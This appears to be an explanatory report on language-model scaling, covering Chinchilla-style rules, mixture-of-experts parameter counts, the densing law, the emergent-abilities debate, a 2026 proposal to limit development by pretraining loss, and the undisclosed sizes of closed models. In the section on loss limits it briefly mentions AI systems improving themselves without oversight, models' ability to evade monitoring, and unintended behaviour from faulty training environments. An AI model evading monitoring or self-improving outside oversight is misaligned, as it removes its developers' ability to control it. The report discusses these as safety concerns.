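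The true gap may be wider. The five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues set aside had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their losses were far higher than the formula predicts. The 725-billion-parameter model would be in the same range. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that their laws contradicted one another at very large scale and would have to break down. They put that point at about 10,000 petaflop-days, almost exactly this budget, though they said the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

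Hoffmann and colleagues also ran this comparison at a smaller scale. For 10²¹ FLOP of training compute, the older rule gives an optimal size of 4.7 billion parameters and theirs gives 2.9 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

### Small models trained for longer than the rule advises

The 20-token rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule is optimal only for that purpose. It ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which depends on the number of parameters and grows with every token the model processes.

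The corrected formula predicts that a model with only 45 billion parameters could match the loss of the 91-billion-parameter model after training on about 4.9 trillion tokens, or 110 per parameter. That would take a third more training compute. But running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the smaller model would need half as much compute to run. Its total compute, including training, would be lower once it had processed about 3.5 trillion tokens for users.

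Many developers have raised the ratio of training data to parameters much further. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta trained its first Llama models on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the version with 8 billion parameters. The paper attributes the shift to demand for models small enough for a phone and to the cost of running models, which it says has overtaken the cost of training them.

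Two models with the same parameter count can be trained with very different amounts of compute. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter, as the rule recommends, would take about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took roughly ninety times as much.

### Total and active parameters

In the models discussed so far, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it has two parameter counts, the total and the number used per token.

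*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The larger, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. The Decoder reported that it was the largest open-weight model available at its release, ahead of Kimi K2.6 with 1.1 trillion.

In an ordinary transformer, each layer has one feed-forward part. Each of V4-Pro's 61 layers has 385 smaller ones, called experts. One of them processes every token, and the model selects six of the other 384 for each token. An expert consists mainly of three tables of 7,168 × 3,072 weights, about 66 million in all. The arithmetic explains both counts:

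all experts: 61 × 385 × 66 million ≈ 1.55 trillion

experts in use: 61 × 7 × 66 million ≈ 28 billion

Attention and the other shared parts make up most of the remaining 21 billion active parameters.

V4-Pro has nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses less than a third as many for each token. For storage, the total matters, because all 1.6 trillion parameters have to be kept. But the space they take up also depends on the number of bits per parameter. DeepSeek stores the experts' weights at four bits each instead of the more common sixteen, which shrinks them from about 3.1 terabytes to 0.8.

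Training compute depends mainly on the active count. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so the rule of six gives

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Using the total count by mistake would put training compute at 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, about 33 times too high, which could put a model on the wrong side of a legal compute threshold. The rule of 20 training tokens per parameter also becomes ambiguous. V4-Pro trained on 21 tokens per parameter by its total count, but 673 per active parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues worked out the rule for models that use every parameter for every token, so it doesn't specify which ratio to use.

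Even the active parameter count is a poor guide to compute when inputs are very long, because much of the compute goes to comparing tokens with one another. V4-Pro has more active parameters than the 37 billion in its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. But with a million tokens of input, it needs only 27% as much compute per token, because DeepSeek redesigned the attention mechanism, which makes these comparisons.

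DeepSeek tested the pretrained versions of three of its models under the same conditions. The scores are percentages.

| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
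| BigCodeBench (programming) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |

V4-Flash has less than half as many parameters as V3.2 by either count, but it scored higher on 17 of the 24 tests. DeepSeek credits better architecture, data and training methods. Size still helped, since V4-Pro had the best score on most tests. Its lead was modest on exam questions and very large on factual ones, which fits later evidence that facts are hard to store in fewer parameters. V3.2, the oldest of the three models, did best on BigCodeBench.

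### Distillation and post-training

A model's own parameters and training data may not account for everything it learned. In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model, which is often larger.

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only from the token that came next in the text, such as "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is". In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to all possible next tokens. The teacher might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 6%, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. Each example therefore carries more information, because the student also learns which mistakes are plausible. The student's parameter count doesn't reflect this benefit, and its training compute doesn't include the compute used for the teacher.

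Google distilled its Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for instance, from one with 27 billion. Distillation does not reliably improve performance per parameter, however. Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed models with the larger models they came from, and only the 9-billion-parameter Gemma performed better for its size than the larger model did. They suspect the other compressed models had too little training.

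DeepSeek used distillation differently in post-training, to combine the skills of several specialist models in one. It made the specialists from its pretrained model, training each in an area such as mathematics or programming, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning. More than ten of these specialists then taught a single student model. The student wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities towards those of the specialists.

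Post-training can change what a model does without adding parameters. DeepSeek trained both V4 models to run in three modes, which differ in how much reasoning the model writes out before it answers. In the longest mode, V4-Flash performed about as well on reasoning tests as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, according to DeepSeek. It still trailed V4-Pro on knowledge and on the hardest tasks that involve using tools over many steps. The same weights can therefore score quite differently depending on which mode the user chooses.

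### The "densing law"

If models are getting better for their size, how fast is it happening? Xiao and colleagues, who work at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, proposed a measure they call capability density:

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to match its test scores. The model's density is its effective parameter count divided by its actual count. For example, a model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3.

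The team estimated effective size in two steps because training reference models of every size would cost too much. First, they trained six small models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a formula that predicts the loss on correct test answers from parameters and tokens. Second, because most models that small do no better than guessing on the tests themselves, they used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve linking that loss to test scores. They could then use the curve to convert a model's score to a loss, and the formula to convert that loss to an effective size.

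Xiao and colleagues measured density in 29 open-weight models, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. By 2024 the best models had reached about 3. The highest density to date had doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend they called the densing law. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

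The name suggests stronger evidence than there is. The trend follows only the record-holders, so it doesn't describe a typical new model. The method also extrapolates from tiny reference models to models many times larger. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the choice of tests, and that some developers tune their models to well-known tests or train on text that contains the questions. Either practice would raise a model's density without making it more capable. The team also has an interest in the result because it makes the MiniCPM models, which have some of the highest densities.

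Some of the growth in density comes from longer training. The reference model is always trained on 1 trillion tokens, while developers have used more and more. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens matches one with 23 billion trained on 1 trillion. Its density would be almost 3 with no improvement in method, but training it would take fifteen times as much compute as training the same model on 1 trillion tokens. This is a rough illustration, because the formula predicts a different kind of loss. Longer training can't explain the whole thirtyfold rise, but density can rise because of more training compute, not only better methods.

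Outside opinion of the densing law is mixed. *Or, did a chief scientist of an AI assistant startup conclusively show*, a critical blog post, calls the densing law paper "very suspect" but does not explain why. The post discusses a test of stored facts on which newer open-weight models do no better than older ones of the same size, but argues that this result does not directly refute the law. The law and the test result can both hold if newer models have improved at reasoning and programming but not at remembering facts.

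Prices also fit the general trend. Xiao and colleagues report that a million tokens from a model at the level of GPT-3.5 cost $20 in December 2022, and that the same number from a better model cost $0.075 by August 2024. But faster software and cheaper hardware also lower prices, so the drop doesn't confirm the doubling time. The safest conclusion is that the number of parameters needed for a given test score has fallen quickly, at a rate that depends heavily on the test.

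### Training compute

Training compute avoids some of these problems. It reflects the extra tokens used to train a small model for longer, and it includes only the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model. It still doesn't reflect data quality or what a model gains from training on a teacher model's outputs.

Training compute has also grown much more steadily than parameter counts. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six, which means it doubles roughly every five months. As of September 2026, the largest training run in its public data was for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 1,600 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The data may be missing larger runs, because developers often don't publish the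 figures needed for an estimate.

For a budget that size, the 20-token rule would give a model with about 2 trillion parameters. Kaplan's rule would give one with 68 trillion, more than forty times the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Epoch AI found that longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Runs can't get longer indefinitely, so growth could slow after 2027 unless developers compensate by using more chips at once.

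## 2022 to 2026: do new abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Scaling laws let a developer forecast a model's loss before training it, but loss is an average over all kinds of text. An improvement from 2.00 to 1.96 might come with a large gain in arithmetic ability or none. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether particular abilities appear suddenly as models grow. If they do, a developer could test a series of small models, find them harmless, and still be surprised by what the next larger one can do.

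### The claim of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They added that extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted such an ability. As evidence, they plotted test scores against training compute. In each graph, the score stays near chance while compute grows many times over, then climbs.

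One graph shows scores on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The smaller GPT-3 models got almost nothing right, and scores began to rise at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Scores for LaMDA, Google's family of dialogue models, began to rise only at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ FLOP.

Another graph shows scores on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Google's later model PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and used about eight times GPT-3's training compute, scored above chance. Before PaLM, a researcher could reasonably have concluded from the GPT-3 and Chinchilla scores that more compute would not help.

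Wei and colleagues thought that factors besides model size affected the point at which performance rose above chance. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance, while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. They suggested better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

A few months earlier Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had described the same pattern in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They wrote that a model's loss falls predictably with scale, but specific abilities can appear without warning. They gave the example of three-digit addition, where GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the largest got 80%. They thought this combination created an awkward incentive, because a company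 can be confident enough that a bigger model will be better overall to pay for it, without knowing which abilities, including harmful ones, the model will have.

### How scoring can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of the jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the answers.

Suppose an answer is L tokens long, and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a completely correct answer earns a mark, then

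chance of a mark = p^L

Suppose a ten-token answer is marked correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time will get the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. At 80% accuracy per token, that rises to 11%, and at 95% it rises to 60%. The model's accuracy per token has improved steadily, but a graph of its scores on whole answers makes it seem to go from useless to competent.

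The loss on a token is −ln p, so the same chance equals e^(−L × loss), where "loss" is the average over the answer's tokens. The table shows an invented family of models in which this loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

| Relative size | Loss per answer token | Each token right | All ten tokens right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
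| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

Nothing special happens to the models between the second row and the fourth, yet the score goes from 2% to 37%.

Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% has an 82% chance of getting every question wrong on a 200-question test, which would give it the same score as a model with no ability at all.

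Multiple-choice marking has a similar effect. A model usually gets the mark if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. If a wrong option has a probability of 26%, raising the right option's probability from 20% to 25% doesn't change the score, but raising it to 27% gives the model full marks.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. When they scored each answer by how many tokens would need changing, instead of by whether the whole answer was right, the models improved smoothly with size. When they used many more test questions, even the smaller models did better than chance. They also surveyed BIG-bench, the source of many of Wei and colleagues' examples, and found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under just two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. By choosing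 all-or-nothing scores, they produced similar jumps in small image networks, where nobody had reported any. Kearns lists this sensitivity to scoring among the reasons to distrust benchmarks, along with leaked questions and wrong answer keys.

This could explain part of the jump in three-digit addition. If an answer has three digits and the errors are independent, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the score. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then become 22%, 43% and 93%. The correction is crude because carrying links the digits of a sum, but it makes the early part of the curve much less abrupt. The largest model's gain over the 13-billion-parameter one is still big.

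### Usefulness, loss thresholds and luck

Wei replied in a 2023 blog post that people want an exact answer for a task like arithmetic. A sum with two of its three digits right is still wrong, a program with one wrong token may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. Partial credit helps a researcher forecast progress but has little value to the person who needed the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues did not dispute this, and wrote that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

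Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave a different reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved copies during training, and compared each copy's test scores with its pretraining loss. Copies with the same loss scored about the same, whether they came from a small model trained for longer or a larger one trained briefly. On exam questions and school mathematics problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. This pattern remained when the team replaced right-or-wrong marking with scores based on the probability of the correct option.

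This result is evidence against the view that scoring alone explains emergent abilities. It also changes what "emergent" refers to, because the threshold is a level of loss, and a model of any size that reaches that level can pass it. Training small models for longer, which became common after Chinchilla, would then give them abilities that once appeared only in larger models. However, the figure of 2.2 applies only to that experiment, since loss depends on the test text and on how the software splits it into tokens.

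Chance also affects whether an ability seems to appear suddenly. Most scaling graphs show one training run per size, because large runs are too expensive to repeat. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks many times with different random starting values. On some tasks the runs fell into two groups, one that learned a general solution and one that didn't. The probability of learning the general solution rose gradually with network size. A researcher with a single run at each size could by chance have seen either a sudden jump or a fairly straight line. These were mostly artificial tasks, so nobody knows how many of the jumps reported in 2022 had this cause.

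### Forecasting test scores before training

If abilities improve smoothly under the right measure, a developer should be able to forecast them. OpenAI reported an early success in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), where it predicted GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. Its researchers used the logarithm of the success rate, because 0.01% and 1% are far apart on a logarithmic scale but both look like zero on an ordinary graph. The report also describes a test called hindsight neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

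Another way to predict a jump is to make it appear in smaller models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task and found that they began to beat chance at a smaller size than untuned ones. Fine-tuning on more examples lowered that size further. By fitting this shift and extrapolating back to no fine-tuning, they could predict the jump in models trained with up to four times as much compute. That warning is useful, but with compute growing fivefold a year, it covers less than a year of growth in frontier training.

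In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's loss on correct answers and then used that loss to predict its test scores, much as Xiao and colleagues did for the densing law. Using small models that took 1% of the target models' compute, they predicted the scores of two models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, to within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tests. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that it worked better to skip the loss and fit the logarithm of accuracy directly to training compute. They used models of up to 17 billion parameters.

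Good results like these may come from choosing tests that happen to scale predictably. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published results and found that scores followed a simple trend only 39% of the time. Apparently harmless changes to the experimental set-up could change the trend completely.

Researchers can also predict a model's performance on a new task from its results on other benchmarks. One method, called observational scaling laws, does this by reducing those results to a few underlying capabilities. Kearns found that the main capability it extracted largely reflected the model's size. His own version lets size influence the capabilities but estimates them separately from size, and it allows for errors in the tests. It predicted results more accurately on benchmarks that were not used to fit it.

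All of these methods need an existing test. They can forecast how well a future model will add numbers or answer exam questions, but only after a developer has thought of the ability and written questions to test it.

### OpenAI's loss figures

Until November 2026, outsiders had to study loss and ability mainly in models much smaller than the leading ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, then published loss measurements for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a network to predict, or equivalently compress, a huge amount of data.

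The equivalence between prediction and compression is a standard result. A token that the model gave probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means a smaller file. Log-perplexity, the measure Pachocki used, is the same as the pretraining loss.

On Pachocki's chart, GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and new mathematical results begin at about 0.76. At these losses, the model's probability for the right answer on a typical token is 37%, 40% and 47%. These differences are small for one token but multiply over a long text. An average loss of 0.76 makes a 100-token passage about three million times as probable as an average loss of 0.91 does.

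The chart also fits the contrast that Ganguli and colleagues drew. Its vertical axis is the quantity that scaling laws predict, but, as the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes the remark and points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The post concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

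Then the loss began to drop faster. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because the second line covers less than a year. It ranges from about four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

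Some of the pattern could come from the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape was an artefact, and critics also noted that recent models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer turned a 1,000-token passage into 950 tokens, the loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 0.96 even if the model predicted the passage equally well. Left uncorrected, such a change could hide progress around 2024, but it couldn't produce the drop in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

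A real drop could also have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing capacity that had grown in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. gw criticised METR for leaving out this explanation and called it the hypothesis that others have to beat. If this explanation is right, the recent slope includes a good deal of catching up and should not continue indefinitely.

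The chart can't settle the question because its horizontal axis is the date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effects of larger training runs from those of better methods.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, published Anthropic's loss curve in response. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

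His examples compare losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one number. The table gives the values from his post, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3, but its score is 12 points worse. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but different scores, though the differences were smaller, with scores of 130, 133 and 140.

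These pairs are consistent with the findings of Du and colleagues, who compared pretrained models before any reinforcement learning. But a developer can't learn everything about a finished product from a loss threshold. Even if an ability requires a certain level of loss, the developer may still need further training to bring it out.

They may also explain a puzzle in METR's analysis. The loss fell much faster in 2026, but two indexes of finished models' capabilities, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching speed-up. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance by working through a problem at length before answering. According to Techkoll's summary, this kind of progress can raise test scores while the loss stays nearly flat. OpenAI could have relied more on it before 2026 and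 more on pretraining afterwards, with overall capabilities rising at a steady rate. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

The timing of earlier accelerations fits the view that the best models' abilities change suddenly when a company adopts a new method, with no need for a critical model size to explain it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist separates the index by company and finds that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up only in late 2025, possibly because they received large-scale training in reasoning later.

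Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much models improve in ways that loss doesn't measure. He measured the loss of the pretrained versions of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and adjusted it for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from that loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress occurred without any change in loss, though the plausible range is wide, from 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured loss on web text or code, which suggests that OpenAI's choice of code for its own chart may not matter much.

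### Should companies limit development by loss?

Pachocki published the figures because he wanted companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to hold back at each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to go further. He accepted that publication would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

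Loss has advantages for this purpose. A limit on training compute becomes looser every year as developers learn to get more from the same compute, while a limit on loss would account for those gains. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who preferred loss to compute for this reason. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has also held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Developers can also track loss during pretraining, before the model is finished.

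Kaplan welcomed the proposal and offered to work on shared measures. He too wanted to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, but he had three objections to using loss as the limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) sets them out.

Going by the table above, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

Kaplan also thought the number was easy to manipulate, because a company could avoid the limit by changing its training so that the measured loss got worse while the model lost no ability. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could be extremely capable in every other way. Subtler tricks would be hard to check for at present. Each company measures loss with its own code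 and on its own text, so even honest figures from OpenAI and Anthropic can be compared only by their slopes.

His remaining objection was that a limit only on pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica raises the related concern that companies could spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train, to use once it was lifted.

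Ivanov's rough estimate suggests that a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, if the open-weight trend applied to the leading closed models. He points out that this slowdown might be worth having, or even be the right amount. The slowdown could also be smaller, since his data come from a period when companies were free to improve pretraining and had less reason to look for gains elsewhere.

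Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers that both men want to avoid, but they depend on tests that share the difficulties of benchmarks, and a company can measure them fully only after training the model. The two proposals differ less than the exchange might suggest, because Pachocki asked for loss "and other measurements" from the start and Kaplan still includes loss. Kaplan's evidence is strong enough to rule out loss as the only limit, but it is a weaker argument against using loss as an early warning.

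### Three meanings of "qualitatively different"

People often describe large models as qualitatively different from small ones, and they can mean quite separate things by it.

People who say an ability appears suddenly may mean that scores stay near chance as models grow, then rise steeply. Researchers have found many such jumps, but the model size at which they occur depends on the training data, the length of training and how answers are scored. A jump at 13 billion parameters in one family of models is therefore weak evidence that another family will show one at the same size.

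People who say an ability appeared suddenly may mean that a smooth improvement has crossed a threshold of usefulness. Suppose a program must carry out 100 steps in a row without a mistake. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes 37% of its jobs. At 99.9%, it finishes 90%. That gain of less than one percentage point per step could turn a program that needs constant supervision into one that many people would leave to work alone. The threshold depends on the job, and is higher for calculating a drug dose than for drafting a translation.

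Or they may mean that people can use the model in a new way. In-context learning is the clearest case, because it let people give a model a new task without any further training. Another case is asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering. Wei and colleagues found that this helped only in models trained with around 10²³ FLOP or more, at about 100 billion parameters, and counted it as emergent. Developers have since trained much smaller models to write out their reasoning, and the smallest reasoning model in Ivanov's sample has 8 billion parameters.

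## 2023 to 2026: companies stop publishing model sizes, and outsiders estimate them

Since 2023, the developers of the best-known closed models have mostly stopped publishing how large those models are. Outsiders can count the parameters of an open-weight model by downloading it, but they can't do this with a closed model, so researchers have tried to estimate its size from its speed and price, the facts it has stored and the numbers its API returns.

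### What OpenAI published about GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-3 was a closed model too, but OpenAI described it in detail. The 2020 paper gave the model's parameter count, number of layers and width, the number of training tokens, and the share of training text from each source. Anyone could work out the training compute from these figures.

The technical report for GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave test scores but "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute" or training data. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) used this statement as an example of an industry becoming as opaque as social media companies had been.

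Competition is a more convincing reason than safety for withholding a model's size, because size gives rivals a rough idea of what the model costs to run, and so of how much profit its price includes. Safety is a better reason to withhold training methods than a parameter count, because the count is little use to an imitator who lacks the data and the methods. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that companies make both arguments, but replied that these companies openly admit their models carry enormous risks, and that secrecy does not reduce the value of outside scrutiny.

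### Scoring companies on what they disclose

The index scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. In the first two editions, 32 of them covered the resources that went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. One of these was whether the company disclosed the wages it paid for data work. Another 33 covered the model itself, including its size, and 35 covered its distribution and use.

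| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | A search of public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from 7 companies, a search for the other 6 |

In 2023 Meta scored highest, with 54 points for Llama 2, and Amazon scored lowest, with 12 for Titan Text. Developers of open-weight models earned 53% of the available points on resources, compared with 9% for developers of closed models.

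For the next edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked 19 developers to report on their own practices and scored the 14 that agreed. The average score rose by 21 points, and much of the rise came from information that companies released as part of this process. On average, each company disclosed information on 16.6 indicators that it had not made public before. OpenAI's score rose by only one point.

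The average then fell back to 41. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, concluded that the earlier progress had been reversed. The scores alone can't establish how much companies' behaviour changed, because the team had rewritten the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. It also scored six companies that had not sent a report, while the 2024 edition had left such companies out. Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs the index, reports in its summary *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that 30% of the companies approached in 2025 agreed to send a report, down from 74% the year before.

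A company's score also depends on which of its models is assessed. Mistral, a French company, lost 37 points. The team had scored it on an open-weight model in 2024, but Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Mistral Medium 3, a closed model, for 2025. Other companies more clearly disclosed less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, for example, reported the training compute, energy use and carbon emissions of its main model in 2024 but not in 2025.

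IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in any edition of the index, so a company can sell models and still disclose nearly everything the index asks about. The next two highest scorers, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to businesses. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Neither shares any information about its training data, its models' risks or its efforts to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

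In 2025, companies most often withheld information about training data, training compute, how people use their models and how that use affects the economy. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for information about the model itself. One indicator in that category covers size, but it also requires the architecture and other basic facts, so a company that published only a parameter count could still fail it.

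### Estimating size from speed and price

A company that sells access to a model reveals the model's speed and price, which both depend partly on its size. To produce a token, the chips have to read the parameters they need from memory. If a group of chips can read 40 terabytes a second and the parameters in use fill 400 gigabytes, the chips can read those parameters at most 100 times a second. This limits each user to about 100 tokens a second unless the company uses a technique that produces several tokens per reading. On the same chips, a model half the size could run twice as fast.

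The price a company charges per token is a rough upper limit on what the token costs to produce. If a chip rents for $3 an hour and produces 500 tokens a second across all its users, a million tokens cost $1.67 to produce. A company that charges $10 for them could be running a larger model or making a large profit.

Erdil (2024) applied this kind of reasoning to GPT-4o in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*. OpenAI was serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charging $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or roughly 200 billion parameters, using a model of the cost of running GPT-4 on NVIDIA's H200 chips. He put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o, at around 400 billion.

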